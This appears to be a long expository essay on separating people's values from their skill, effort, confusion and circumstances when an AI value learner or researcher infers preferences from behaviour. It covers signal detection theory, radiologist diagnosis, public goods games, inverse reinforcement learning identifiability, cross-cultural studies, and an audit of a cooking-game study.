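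*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, leads to a different conclusion. In its standard version, each traveler gives the volunteer an impression of need. Travelers who want help give stronger impressions on average than those who don't, but the two groups' impressions form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The volunteer offers help whenever the impression passes a threshold. The *sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, $c$, is zero midway between the centers, positive for a volunteer who needs more convincing and negative for one who needs less.

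If $H$ is the share of travelers in need who get an offer, and $F$ is the share of other travelers who get one, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. About 84 percent of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its center, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1. In the same way, $z(0.69)$ is about 0.5, $z(0.31)$ about −0.5 and $z(0.16)$ about −1. The table adds a West station, where the volunteers rarely make needless offers.

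| Station | Offers to travelers in need | Offers to others | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| South | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| West | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The South and West volunteers help the same share of travelers in need, but for different reasons. The South volunteers are worse than the North volunteers at telling who wants help, but no less willing to give it. The West volunteers can tell as well as the North volunteers but are less willing to help.

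The calculation requires knowing which travelers wanted help. Without their answers, the researcher has only the share of all travelers who got an offer, which depends on how many wanted help. If half the travelers want help, North and South volunteers both make offers to 50 percent. If four in five want help, North volunteers make offers to 70 percent and South volunteers to 61 percent. If only one in five does, the figures are 30 and 39 percent, and the South volunteers look more generous.

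Equal thresholds don't always mean equal concern, because sensible people adjust their thresholds to their skill. Suppose half the travelers want help, and every volunteer considers overlooking one of them 2.7 times as bad as making a needless offer. The best threshold is −0.5 for a volunteer with a sensitivity of 2 and −1 for a volunteer with a sensitivity of 1. Both will help 93 percent of the travelers who want help, but the more skilled volunteer will make needless offers to 31 percent of the others, and the less skilled one to 69 percent. An observer might think the less skilled volunteer is kinder, but she is only making up for poorer judgment. Multiplying the threshold by the sensitivity corrects for this and gives −1 for both. The product is zero at both North and South stations, so the conclusion that volunteers there are equally willing to help still holds, provided travelers at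 both stations want help equally often and the volunteers know how often that is.

Doctors sometimes show a similar pattern. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners who judged whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. The highest sensitivity was 2.52. The two examiners with the lowest sensitivities, 0.97 and 0.83, were also the only two with negative thresholds, so they were the most willing to call a growth malignant.

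### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Six examiners are too few to establish a general pattern. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) covers thousands of radiologists and 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia, just as judges differ in how often they grant bail. Much of the earlier research assumed that such differences come only from preferences, such as how much a radiologist fears missing a case.

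The economists often could not tell whether a patient who had taken antibiotics had actually had pneumonia. But patients who go home with untreated pneumonia usually get worse, so the economists counted a missed diagnosis whenever an undiagnosed patient came back and was diagnosed with pneumonia within ten days.

Chan and his colleagues also needed each radiologist to have similar patients. X-rays usually go to whichever radiologist is free, so at a given place and time, chance largely determines who reads which. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment*. To check it, they used 77 facts about the patients and the X-ray orders. These facts strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but only weakly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. The small imbalance between radiologists' patients was negligible at 44 of the 104 sites, and the main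 result was even stronger there.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer, because lowering the threshold can only catch more cases.

If two radiologists see similar patients, and one both diagnoses more patients and misses more cases, that radiologist must be less skilled. The same is true if one diagnoses two fewer patients per hundred but misses three more cases, because two extra diagnoses could have prevented at most two misses.

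These comparisons can rank some pairs of radiologists, but they don't measure how much skill matters. To measure that, Chan and colleagues fitted a model that defines a radiologist's skill as the correlation between their impression of an X-ray and the patient's true condition. The correlation ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. In the model, radiologists then set their thresholds for diagnosis according to how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. On average they treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9 between the same percentiles. Less skilled radiologists tended to diagnose more patients, which is sensible when they are unsure and consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

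When the economists gave all the radiologists in the model the same skill, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 percent and variation in miss rates by 78 percent. Giving them all the same preferences instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29 percent and had no significant effect on miss rates. A value learner that attributed every difference in diagnosis rates to caution would have been badly wrong. A hospital that made the same mistake might order everyone to diagnose at the same rate, and the economists found that such an order could do more harm than good.

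The percentages, but not the rankings of pairs, depend on the model's assumption that impressions follow bell curves. The estimated preferences are also less certain than they look, because an overconfident radiologist may set a threshold that suits a more skilled colleague and so appear to have different priorities. Measured skill may also include effort, because the more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports.

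### Trying hard on a test

When a test doesn't affect grades, a gap in scores between countries may partly reflect how hard students try, though people often attribute it to ability. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered to pay students at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai for correct answers. Scores rose substantially among the American students but not among the Shanghai students.

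Payment did not close the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, Shanghai students, paid or unpaid, got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. But according to the site's headline, the effect could be enough to lift the American ranking in mathematics from 36th in the world to 19th. Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told the site that the gaps reflect "some combination of ability and motivation".

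Suppose payment raises one group's average score from 40 to 46 while another group's stays at 80. Differences in effort then account for at least 6 points of the original 40-point gap. They could account for more, because the first group may not have tried as hard as it could even when paid.

The unchanged scores in Shanghai are harder to interpret, because the students may already have been doing their best, or money may not have motivated them to try harder. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) found that money's advantage over psychological incentives is larger in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic cultures than elsewhere. If that applies to the Shanghai students, their scores may understate their ability too.

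The difference in effort also doesn't establish a difference in how much students value education. An American student who makes little effort on a researcher's test may work hard for an exam that counts toward college. A student in Shanghai may try hard on every test because teachers expect it, whatever she thinks of the subject. The American students' improvement shows that they could do better and had not thought this test worth more effort. To learn how much they value education, an investigator would have to look at work they believe matters.

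### Cooperating with computers

People can also try hard and fail to get what they want because they misunderstand how to get it. This possibility has led to a dispute about public goods games, which economists often use to measure concern for others. In a common version for four players, each unit a player puts in the common pot pays each player 0.4 units, so the giver loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Around 60 percent of players give more when the others give more. Many researchers call them *conditional cooperators* and attribute their behavior to a concern for fairness.

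In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a public-goods game with computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's generosity. The players divided into the same types as before, and those who misunderstood the game tended to give more.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger test with 845 people in Lausanne, Switzerland. Each participant stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players, once with human partners and once with computers. The instructions said the computers would contribute at random, and participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with computers.

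| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of money given | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

Someone motivated only by fairness would cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing. Only 7 percent of the participants did this. Even when the form came filled in with zeros, 70 percent of the 64 people who received it changed some of them to give money to computers.

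The researchers suspect that many players wrongly believe they will earn the most by taking account of what others give. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports this suspicion, reporting that giving fell most over repeated rounds when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others had given.

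A player who understands the game perfectly might still give to a computer out of habit. The Lausanne researchers accept this possibility, but reply that players could also give to anonymous strangers in a laboratory out of habit, so the game would still be a poor measure of social preferences. The habit may still be useful to someone comparing groups, who may have good reason to count it as one of a group's values if people share without thinking because they grew up believing in sharing.

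Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argue that players give to other people mostly because of social preferences. They trained players more thoroughly and required them to pass a quiz before starting. By their own test, at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game. Players gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of behavioral types also differed. The researchers suggest that players who gave to computers may have been following social norms.

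*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that Wang's team, in one experiment, also asked players whether the contribution that earns them the most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74 percent of the players got this wrong after passing the quiz. They may have believed that their own contribution could influence the others in the same round. Wang's test could not detect this mistake, because it told players what the others had already contributed. Wang's team found no significant link between this mistake and players' behavioral types, but with 72 players they could easily have missed one.

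The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. People in Lausanne also gave more to humans than to computers, so concern for others probably explains some of the giving. Wang's results don't rule out that confusion contributes too.

The computer game is useful for comparing groups even if this dispute continues. Suppose the members of a rowing club give 50 percent of their money to people and 40 percent to computers, while the members of a choir give 35 and 15 percent. The rowers give more to people, but the choir's giving rises by 20 percentage points when the recipients are people rather than computers, and the rowers' by only 10. An investigator who used only the game with people would miss this. Subtracting the computer result removes the effect of confusion if confusion affects both games equally. It also removes the effect of any habit of sharing, so the investigator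 should report the comparison both with and without the subtraction.

### Learning rewards and limitations together

A value learner could in principle infer a person's limitations along with their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that allowed for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. If a woman on her way to a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop instead, an ordinary value learner infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their program could also infer that she had meant to eat at the café but gave in to temptation. People who were shown the same kinds of choices also explained them by mistakes and temptation. But the program could account only for limitations its designers had thought of.

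Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to do without a predefined list of biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people planned, including their biases, while also inferring their rewards. This could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this usually worsened the estimates more than learning the biases improved them.

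People also get better with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a person who is still learning sees the reward from each choice, while an observer sees only the choices. How the person learns affects what the observer can infer.

Suppose we know only that the person's choices improve until, on average, they earn almost as much as the best option would. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by always predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. If the best and worst options differ by at most one unit, the observer's total loss from wrong predictions will be at most one unit more than the person's own loss while learning.

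But the observer cannot learn how much better the best option is. The proof uses the case of someone who picks the same option every time. All the options may be equally good, or the chosen one may be the only one worth anything. The behavior is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards will be wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. An observer of a helping game might therefore learn that a player prefers sharing to keeping, but not whether she would still share if it took twice as long.

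The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that depends on how inferior they seem, as in the choice rule with $\beta$ and no default. If the person's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, the observer can infer the differences in reward from how often the person chooses each option. The average error shrinks toward zero as long as the person keeps trying every option often enough. This calculation requires knowing $\beta$, so it does not remove the ambiguity between attention and values.

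Even when the observer knows $\beta$, early mistakes can distort a comparison for a long time. Suppose two players both value sharing by 1 unit more than keeping, and $\beta$ is 1. The experienced player shares 73 percent of the time from the start. The beginner chooses at random for the first 20 decisions and then behaves like the experienced player. The observer would infer a value difference of only 0.5 from the beginner's expected record after 40 decisions, 0.9 after 200, and slightly less than 1 even after 1,000.

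### Measuring ability and giving practice

The investigator can avoid much of this distortion by measuring ability separately. For a kitchen game, she could show players short clips in which the program determines whether the other chef needs an onion, and ask them which chefs need one. Players don't have to give up an onion to answer, so their answers depend much less on generosity than their choices in the game do. She can calculate each group's sensitivity from these answers. She could measure keyboard skill by timing how quickly players move an onion to a marked square. Paying a random half of each group for good performance would show whether low scores partly reflect low effort.

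The calculation fails for a player who makes no false alarms, because $z(0)$ is infinitely negative. Researchers often add half a case to each count to avoid this. With only ten clips per player, that correction can noticeably change the result, so the investigator should use many more clips.

Next, players should practice until their performance levels off, for example until they go three rounds without improving. Giving everyone the same amount of practice is easier, but it leaves slower learners less skilled. Players should practice alone, because a partner would teach them more than how to use the controls. In the cooking-game study, players who had received onions later shared more. If the game involves money, players also need to practice working out what each choice pays, using made-up examples that don't suggest what others will give.

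Some groups will still perform worse after practice, perhaps because their members are older or have poorer eyesight. The investigator can then vary how difficult it is to help. If the groups differ only in skill, the gap should shrink as helping gets easier and disappear when anyone can help by pressing one key. If they differ in how much they care, some gap should remain even then.

This test works only if players have to give up enough to help. If sharing takes no effort and no points, almost everyone in both groups may share, which would hide a real difference in values along with the difference in skill. One solution is to replace the walk to the bridge with a single key press that deducts a fixed number of points from the player, and to choose a number at which about half the players in a pilot help.

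## Changing the situation and seeing whether the difference remains

Letting everyone help with a single key press tests whether skill explains a gap between groups. An investigator can test any other constraint she can change in the same way, by putting both groups under the same new conditions and seeing whether the gap stays, shrinks or reverses.

### Two groups under two conditions

Suppose a supermarket collects tins for a food bank at two branches, and shoppers at Mill Road donate less often than those at Park Lane. Each branch keeps its collection box at the customer desk, a minute's walk from the tills. On a randomly chosen half of days, staff put the box beside the tills instead. This is a *crossed design*, because the investigator observes every combination of group and condition. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

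| Result | Mill Road, desk | Park Lane, desk | Mill Road, tills | Park Lane, tills | Gap at desk | Gap at tills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| Gap stays | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gap reverses | 10% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 20 | −10 |

The *interaction* is the amount by which the gap changes from one condition to the other. It is 20 points if the gap closes, zero if the gap stays the same, and 30 if it reverses. A nonzero interaction shows that the walk affected the two groups differently. If the gap closes, the walk is a good explanation for the original gap. Perhaps more of the Mill Road shoppers have a bus to catch.

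Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the investigator measures the gap in percentage points or in log odds. In the row where the gap stays, moving the box raised donations by 20 points at both branches. But it multiplied the odds of donating by 3.9 at Mill Road and by only 2.3 at Park Lane, so the gap in log odds fell from 1.35 to 0.85. In the choice rule with $\beta$ and $\eta$, sparing people a walk adds to the log odds. An investigator who relies on that rule should therefore compare log odds, and would conclude that the walk accounts for part of the gap. She should choose the scale before she sees the data. If the gap closes completely or reverses, it will do so on both scales.

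Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data. With equal numbers of people in all four cells, it takes about twice as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the gap at the desk. If the interaction is half as large as the gap, it takes about eight times as many to detect it as reliably. So a small study that finds no interaction does not show that the constraint is irrelevant.

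### What a surviving gap leaves open

If the gap stays, the investigator still can't conclude that Park Lane's shoppers care more about hungry people, because she has made only the walk equal. Mill Road's shoppers may have less money, or may distrust collections because somebody once stole the tins. The staff there may have put the box behind a display of flowers, so the new condition wasn't really the same at both branches.

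Randomly choosing the days does not remove this problem. The investigator can be confident that moving the box caused the change in donations, but nobody randomly assigned shoppers to branches, so anything that differs between the people who shop at Mill Road and at Park Lane could explain the gap that remains. She can test other constraints in the same way, for example by giving shoppers at both branches a free tin that they can keep or donate. Each explanation she rules out strengthens the case for a difference in values, but only if she started with a good list of explanations.

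A gap that closes can also mislead. Collecting at the tills removes one constraint but adds another, because a cashier can see who donates. If that embarrasses Mill Road's shoppers into giving, the branches may end up equal even though Park Lane's shoppers care more.

### Giving people something to share

Pisor and colleagues report a comparison of this kind from the Colombian fishing community, where many residents had fled the country's internal conflicts. In 2016, Cody Ross, one of the researchers, collected data on who gave food or money to whom. In 2017, he had 93 residents play three games with photographs of people from the community. In the allocation game, players received coins and decided how to distribute them. In the taking game, players could take coins already placed on the photographs or leave them there. In the costly reduction game, players could pay to reduce what someone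 else received.

People who were short of food or depressed gave to others less often than everyone else in daily life, but just as often in the allocation game. A value learner trained on daily life would have inferred that hungry people cared less about their neighbors, but a better explanation is that they had nothing to give.

Other patterns remained when the situation changed. People gave more to relatives, friends and members of their own ethnic group in the allocation game, as they did in daily life.

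The allocation game still limited players' choices because they did not have enough coins for everyone. In the taking game, they could leave coins on every photograph. Players were more likely to leave coins for people who were short of food, people who could not work and indigenous people, who generally lived in harder circumstances. They were more likely to take coins from the wealthy and from people with a strong grip. Few players paid to reduce anyone's coins, but those who did were more likely to target wealthy people. Most players told Ross afterward that they had seen both games, especially the taking game, as a chance to help those in greatest need.

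The comparison has weaknesses. The games differed from daily life in more than players' resources, since players also decided confidentially and with money they had not earned. The photographs included members of players' own households, so some players may have benefited from their own gifts. In the taking game, players could be generous by doing nothing, so they may have left some coins out of a habit of leaving things alone, though that would not explain why they took more from the wealthy than from the poor. With 93 players, Ross could also have missed a moderate difference between people who were short of food and everyone else.

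### Waiting for marshmallows and for gifts

A gap can also reverse, as it did in a study of how long children wait for a treat. Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, tested 80 children in Japan and 58 in the United States, all aged four or five. Each child could have one treat right away, or two if they waited up to 15 minutes for the experimenter to come back. The treat was either a marshmallow or a wrapped box containing a small toy, chosen at random for each child. The table gives the median wait, which about half the children reached or exceeded.

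| | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

Researchers often treat waiting for a marshmallow as a measure of self-control. Someone who used only marshmallows would conclude that the Japanese children were more patient, and someone who used only gifts would conclude the opposite.

The researchers had predicted this interaction from everyday customs. Japanese children usually wait to eat until everyone has been served, at home and at school. American children more often have to wait to open presents, for example until the end of a birthday party.

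Parents' answers to a questionnaire support the part about food. Japanese children had stronger habits of waiting to eat, and children with stronger habits waited longer for marshmallows but not for gifts. For marshmallows, the correlation between habit and waiting was 0.57 among the Japanese children but only 0.26 among the Americans, which was not statistically significant.

The evidence about gifts is weaker because the researchers did not measure habits of waiting to open them. The American children may have waited because they thought a second gift was worth it, rather than out of habit. Those who rated opening gifts all gave it the highest possible score, which was above the average for marshmallows. Liking explains the Japanese results less well, since the Japanese children rated gifts and marshmallows about equally.

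A family may consider waiting for others at the table a matter of respect, in which case the habit expresses a value about meals. A system that recorded the habit as general patience would wrongly predict how Japanese children behave with presents.

### Diplomats in the same streets

Researchers can rarely move people to a new environment, but people sometimes move for their own reasons. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied officials from 149 countries who worked at United Nations missions in New York. Diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines, and in about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. Egypt's mission averaged 141 unpaid tickets per diplomat each year, while Norway's had none. Most missions were within a mile of the United Nations complex, so their staff faced much the same shortage of parking.

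Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets. In Fisman and Miguel's model, moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's lowers the expected number by about 80 percent. The pattern held when they controlled for national income, and when they counted only tickets from late at night and far from the United Nations. But the raw correlation was only about 0.18. Kuwait had the most unpaid tickets per diplomat, although it was rated less corrupt than average. Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets, and both were rated more corrupt than average.

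In late 2002, the city began taking diplomatic license plates off cars with several unpaid tickets. Violations fell by more than 98 percent. Egypt's rate dropped from 141 to 0.33, so the difference between Egypt and Norway almost disappeared.

In proportional terms, however, the gap between more and less corrupt countries stayed about the same. The coefficient linking corruption to tickets was 0.57 before the crackdown and changed by only −0.01 afterward. But that change has a standard error of 0.28, so the data are also compatible with a link that almost vanished or nearly doubled.

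The diplomats' parking may not reveal their own values, because some may have feared embarrassment or punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats and parking in New York, mostly about the general problem. A former city commissioner told them that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff over tickets. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, and that if diplomats did fear a reaction at home, their parking would reflect their country's tolerance of corruption.

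The diplomats were also not a random sample of their countries' officials. Fisman and Miguel doubt that selection explains the results, since missions everywhere look for education, experience and good English, but they had no rigorous way to test this. The results could also reflect habit, since a driver who has always parked wherever there was room may keep doing so in New York without any view about whether it is right.

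### The daughters of immigrants

Diplomats bring habits and expectations from the countries where they grew up. Immigrants' children raised in the new country have less direct experience of the old one, so Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, studied American women with immigrant parents. They recorded how many women worked, and how many children women had, in each family's country of origin around 1950. Those figures depend on local wages and laws as well as on people's beliefs and preferences. Fogli and Fernandez argue that because the daughters lived in the United States, only the beliefs and preferences could still affect them.

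The main analysis covered 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 census, grouped by their fathers' country of birth. Women worked about 0.7 hours more a week for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women who worked in that country. They had about 0.22 more children for each additional child that women there had on average.

Gay (2023) replicated the study in *Culture* and obtained similar results from the same census sample. Gay then repeated the analysis on two other samples from that census, which should have given much the same answers. The result for children held up, at about 0.16. The result for work fell to about 0.3 hours in both samples and was no longer statistically significant. Combining all three samples, with more than 20,000 women, gave a statistically significant 0.45 hours. The link with work is probably real but smaller than the original sample suggested.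 Blau, Kahn and colleagues (2008), in *The Transmission of Women's Fertility, Human Capital and Work Orientation*, also found in data up to 2006 that second-generation women's work and fertility tend to follow those of the immigrant generation.

The result for children depends partly on Mexico. When Gay left out women with Mexican fathers, the estimate dropped to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

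Selection could bias such studies in either direction. Emigrants may not share the typical views of their home country, which would make culture's influence look weaker than it is. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Migration and the Epidemiological Approach*, show that relying on self-reported ancestry can also make it look stronger than it is. They could not connect 44 percent of the native-born population to a foreign country of ancestry. People who still call themselves Italian are probably more attached to Italian customs than people with Italian ancestors who don't. Grouping women by their fathers' birthplace, as in the 2009 study, avoids this particular problem.

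Bertoli and colleagues also reanalyzed Fernandez and Fogli's 2006 study of fertility, which did use reported ancestry. The link between fertility and country of ancestry did not hold for the 69 percent of the sample whose families had been in the United States for at least four generations.

A more basic difficulty for a value learner is that Fogli and Fernandez treat beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a woman stays at home because her mother taught her that employers never promote mothers. If she finds out that a local employer does promote them, she may apply for a job. A woman who stays at home because she wants to spend her days with her children probably won't. Both would count as evidence of cultural influence, but only the second woman's choice reflects what she wants.

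### What several environments can identify

IRL researchers have studied the closely related question of how much an observer can learn about a reward function by watching the same person in more than one environment.

Suppose a woman can walk to work through a park or along a street. The park route passes a café where she buys breakfast, and the street route doesn't. Let $p$ be how much more she likes the park than the street, and $c$ how much she values passing the café. If her log odds of taking the park route are 1, the maximum entropy formula gives

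$$p+c=1$$

She may love the park and care nothing for the café, or the reverse. Then the café moves to her office building, so she passes it on either route. If her log odds of taking the park route fall from 1 to 0.3, then $p$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.7.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for people whose choices are random in the way the maximum entropy formula describes. An observer who sees such people pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.

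The observer also doesn't need a second environment if they can watch two people with the same reward but different *discount factors*, meaning that one gives more weight to later rewards. Suppose a colleague has the same tastes as the woman in the example but gives the breakfast at the end of the walk only half as much weight. In the original layout, the colleague's log odds would be $p+0.5c$, or 0.65. Combined with the woman's log odds, this again gives $p=0.3$ and $c=0.7$.

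Observing a second environment helps only if it adds information about the reward. If the town had repainted the park benches instead of moving the café, the observer would have learned $p+c=1$ twice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this, called a *rank condition*, which in effect checks whether the observations supply enough independent equations, and shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also shows that an observer can sometimes act well in a new environment without knowing the full reward. For example, if only the park route passes a café in a third town, knowing $p+c$ is enough to predict the woman's route.

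An observer who can choose the environments can learn faster. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who is free to change how actions lead to outcomes needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. Similarly, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a million possibilities. When the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the most informative one next comes close to the best possible plan.

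These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Suppose roadworks at the new café distract the woman and halve her attention multiplier. Her log odds will then be 0.15 instead of 0.3, and an observer who doesn't know about the distraction will conclude that $p$ is 0.15 and $c$ is 0.85. If the roadworks distract one group of commuters more than another, the observer will wrongly conclude that the groups' tastes differ. An investigator who compares groups across environments should therefore measure attention and skill in each one.

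### When the new situation changes what people want

The calculation also assumes that $p$ and $c$ stay the same when the café moves. But a woman who started walking through the park only for the breakfast may have grown fond of the park after a year of daily walks.

Fisman and Miguel found signs of such a change among the diplomats. Unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer people had been in New York, and the proportional increase was largest for those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a much lower level. The diplomats may have learned that nobody would punish them, which would leave their values unchanged, or they may have gradually stopped caring about the rules. In the second case, an observer who combined data from their first and fourth years would be averaging two different reward functions.

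One way to check is to restore the original situation and see whether the original behavior returns. The cooking-game study did something like this when it had players use the easy kitchen in Rounds 1 and 3. Those who had received onions in between shared more in Round 3, either because they had come to care more about the other chef or because they expected more in return. In both cases, a reward function estimated from Round 1 would have underestimated their sharing in Round 3 unless it accounted for the onions they had received.

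New York did not bring back free parking for diplomats, so Fisman and Miguel could not check whether two or three years of enforcement had made the diplomats more law-abiding. They point to a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky in Argentina, where audits had a lasting effect on corruption, and argue that a temporary measure can have a lasting effect only by changing norms or tastes. But officials who expect the auditors to come back may stay honest without any change in their values.

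An investigator can avoid carryover from one condition to the next by randomly assigning different members of each group to each condition. She then learns only about group averages, because she never sees the same person in both conditions.

How long the change lasts also matters. Japanese children who have waited to eat at meals all their lives will not lose the habit in an afternoon, so a gap that survives a short experiment may be due to habit. Over several years old habits can fade, but people can also acquire new values. A researcher should therefore measure the gap repeatedly. If it closes as soon as she removes a constraint, the constraint probably caused it. If it closes over several years, she should ask people whether they had always wanted to act this way or came to want it after the change.

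## Auditing the cooking-game study and deciding what a system may learn from it

An investigator can run several of these checks on the cooking-game study without recruiting anyone, because Oliveira and colleagues recorded every board position, move, time and score, and published data and code to replicate their findings. Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14, and the agents learned rewards of 0.27 and 0.08, respectively, for the other chef having an onion. An audit should establish how much of either difference reflects what the players cared about.

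The researchers define culture as the values, norms and behaviors that a social group shares. By that definition, an agent that learns a group's habits has learned part of its culture, whatever the reason for those habits. But the researchers also applied the rewards to donations, and a habit of using the bridge is no reason to donate. To guide donations, a value has to be something like concern for the other player, or a rule about helping that players would also follow outside the kitchen.

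### What the players took the game to be

The tutorial seems to have taught everyone the controls. Over the three rounds, every player delivered a soup or gave help at least once, and half did so more than ten times. But the tutorial did not require players to leave an onion on the bridge, so some may have started Round 1 unsure what the bridge was for or what the exclamation mark meant.

Players who understood the controls could still disagree about the game's purpose. A player who thought the two scores on the screen meant the game was a contest had a reason to share nothing, however much she would have cared about a neighbor in need. So did a player who guessed that the other chef was a program. If the White group just had more of these players, it would have shared less.

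Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behavior, not what players believed about the other chef or intended toward it. They also list as a limitation that the game offered only one way to help, which rules out testing measurement invariance.

### Speed, pauses and the sharing ratio

The measure of altruism divides onions shared by soups delivered, which makes it sensitive to skill. Suppose the other chef calls for help four times, and two players each answer one call by sharing one onion. One delivers four soups and scores 0.25. The other is faster, delivers eight soups and scores 0.125. Both responded to the other chef in the same way, though the ratio makes sense if faster players can spare more onions. An analyst could calculate from the recordings the share of calls each player answered, and compare the groups' speeds directly.

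The figures reported as onions shared per soup may really be onions shared per onion cooked. The agents learned from 476 onions that players left on the bridge in Round 1 and 2,482 that they put in their own pots. A soup takes three onions, so those 2,482 onions made at most 827 soups, and the players as a whole shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, far above both group averages. An average over players can differ from a ratio of totals, for example if the players who shared most delivered no soup and so had no ratio. But 476 divided by 2,482 is 0.19, close to the players' overall average of 0.18. If the figures are per onion cooked, faster players would still score lower for the same number of gifts. Anyone who wants to reuse the figures should check the code first.

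The training data leave out the moments when players stood still, so the learner can't distinguish a player who paused for two seconds with an onion in hand, wondering whether to help, from one who never considered helping. An analyst could restore the pauses using the timestamps in the original recordings.

Players put 84 percent of their onions in their own pots, so careless choices would have raised a group's sharing. The pauses might therefore show, unexpectedly, that the Latino players were the more hurried group. Failing to notice the calls would have lowered sharing, so an analyst would need to look separately at how long players took to decide and whether they reacted to the calls at all.

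### Who was in each group

Men made up 48 percent of the Latino group (53 of 110) and 22 percent of the White group (42 of 190), and men shared more than women. The appendix describes the gender difference as about 10 percent, and also as twice the difference between the cultural groups. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, this imbalance would produce a gap of 0.026 between the groups, a quarter of the observed gap. If men shared 0.20 more, it would produce about half.

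Oliveira and colleagues still found a difference between the groups of players after controlling for gender. But the training methods describe no reweighting for the agents, so the agent trained on White players learned mostly from women, while the other learned from men and women in nearly equal numbers. Counting each White man's play about 2.2 times and each White woman's about 0.66 times would give both agents the same mix. Nobody will know how much of the difference between 0.27 and 0.08 comes from gender until someone retrains the agents with these weights.

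Both rewards also lack margins of error. One way to gauge chance variation is to shuffle the labels "Latino" and "White" among the 300 players, train a new pair of agents, and repeat a few hundred times. If shuffled labels often produced differences as large as 0.19, the learned difference could easily be due to chance, even though the difference in the players' behavior is statistically significant.

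The groups also overlap heavily. The gap of 0.10 is 0.42 times the combined standard deviation of 0.238. If sharing followed two bell curves that far apart, about 34 percent of White players would share more than the average Latino player. A randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical. These percentages are rough, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and the real distributions are lopsided.

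The published test result leads to a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves. Group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing, so predicting each player's sharing from their group's average would reduce errors by only about 2 percent compared with making the same prediction for everybody.

### What the learned rewards leave out

The eighteen numbers that described each moment to the learner did not include the clock, the scores, whether the other chef was calling for help, or whether the other chef had helped before.

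The last omission matters because players who received onions in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as in Round 1. If they started near the overall average of 0.18, one minute of being helped changed their sharing by more than the gap between the groups. By Round 3, that gap was no longer significant. An agent with rewards fixed after Round 1 would treat a neighbor who had helped it the same as one who had refused.

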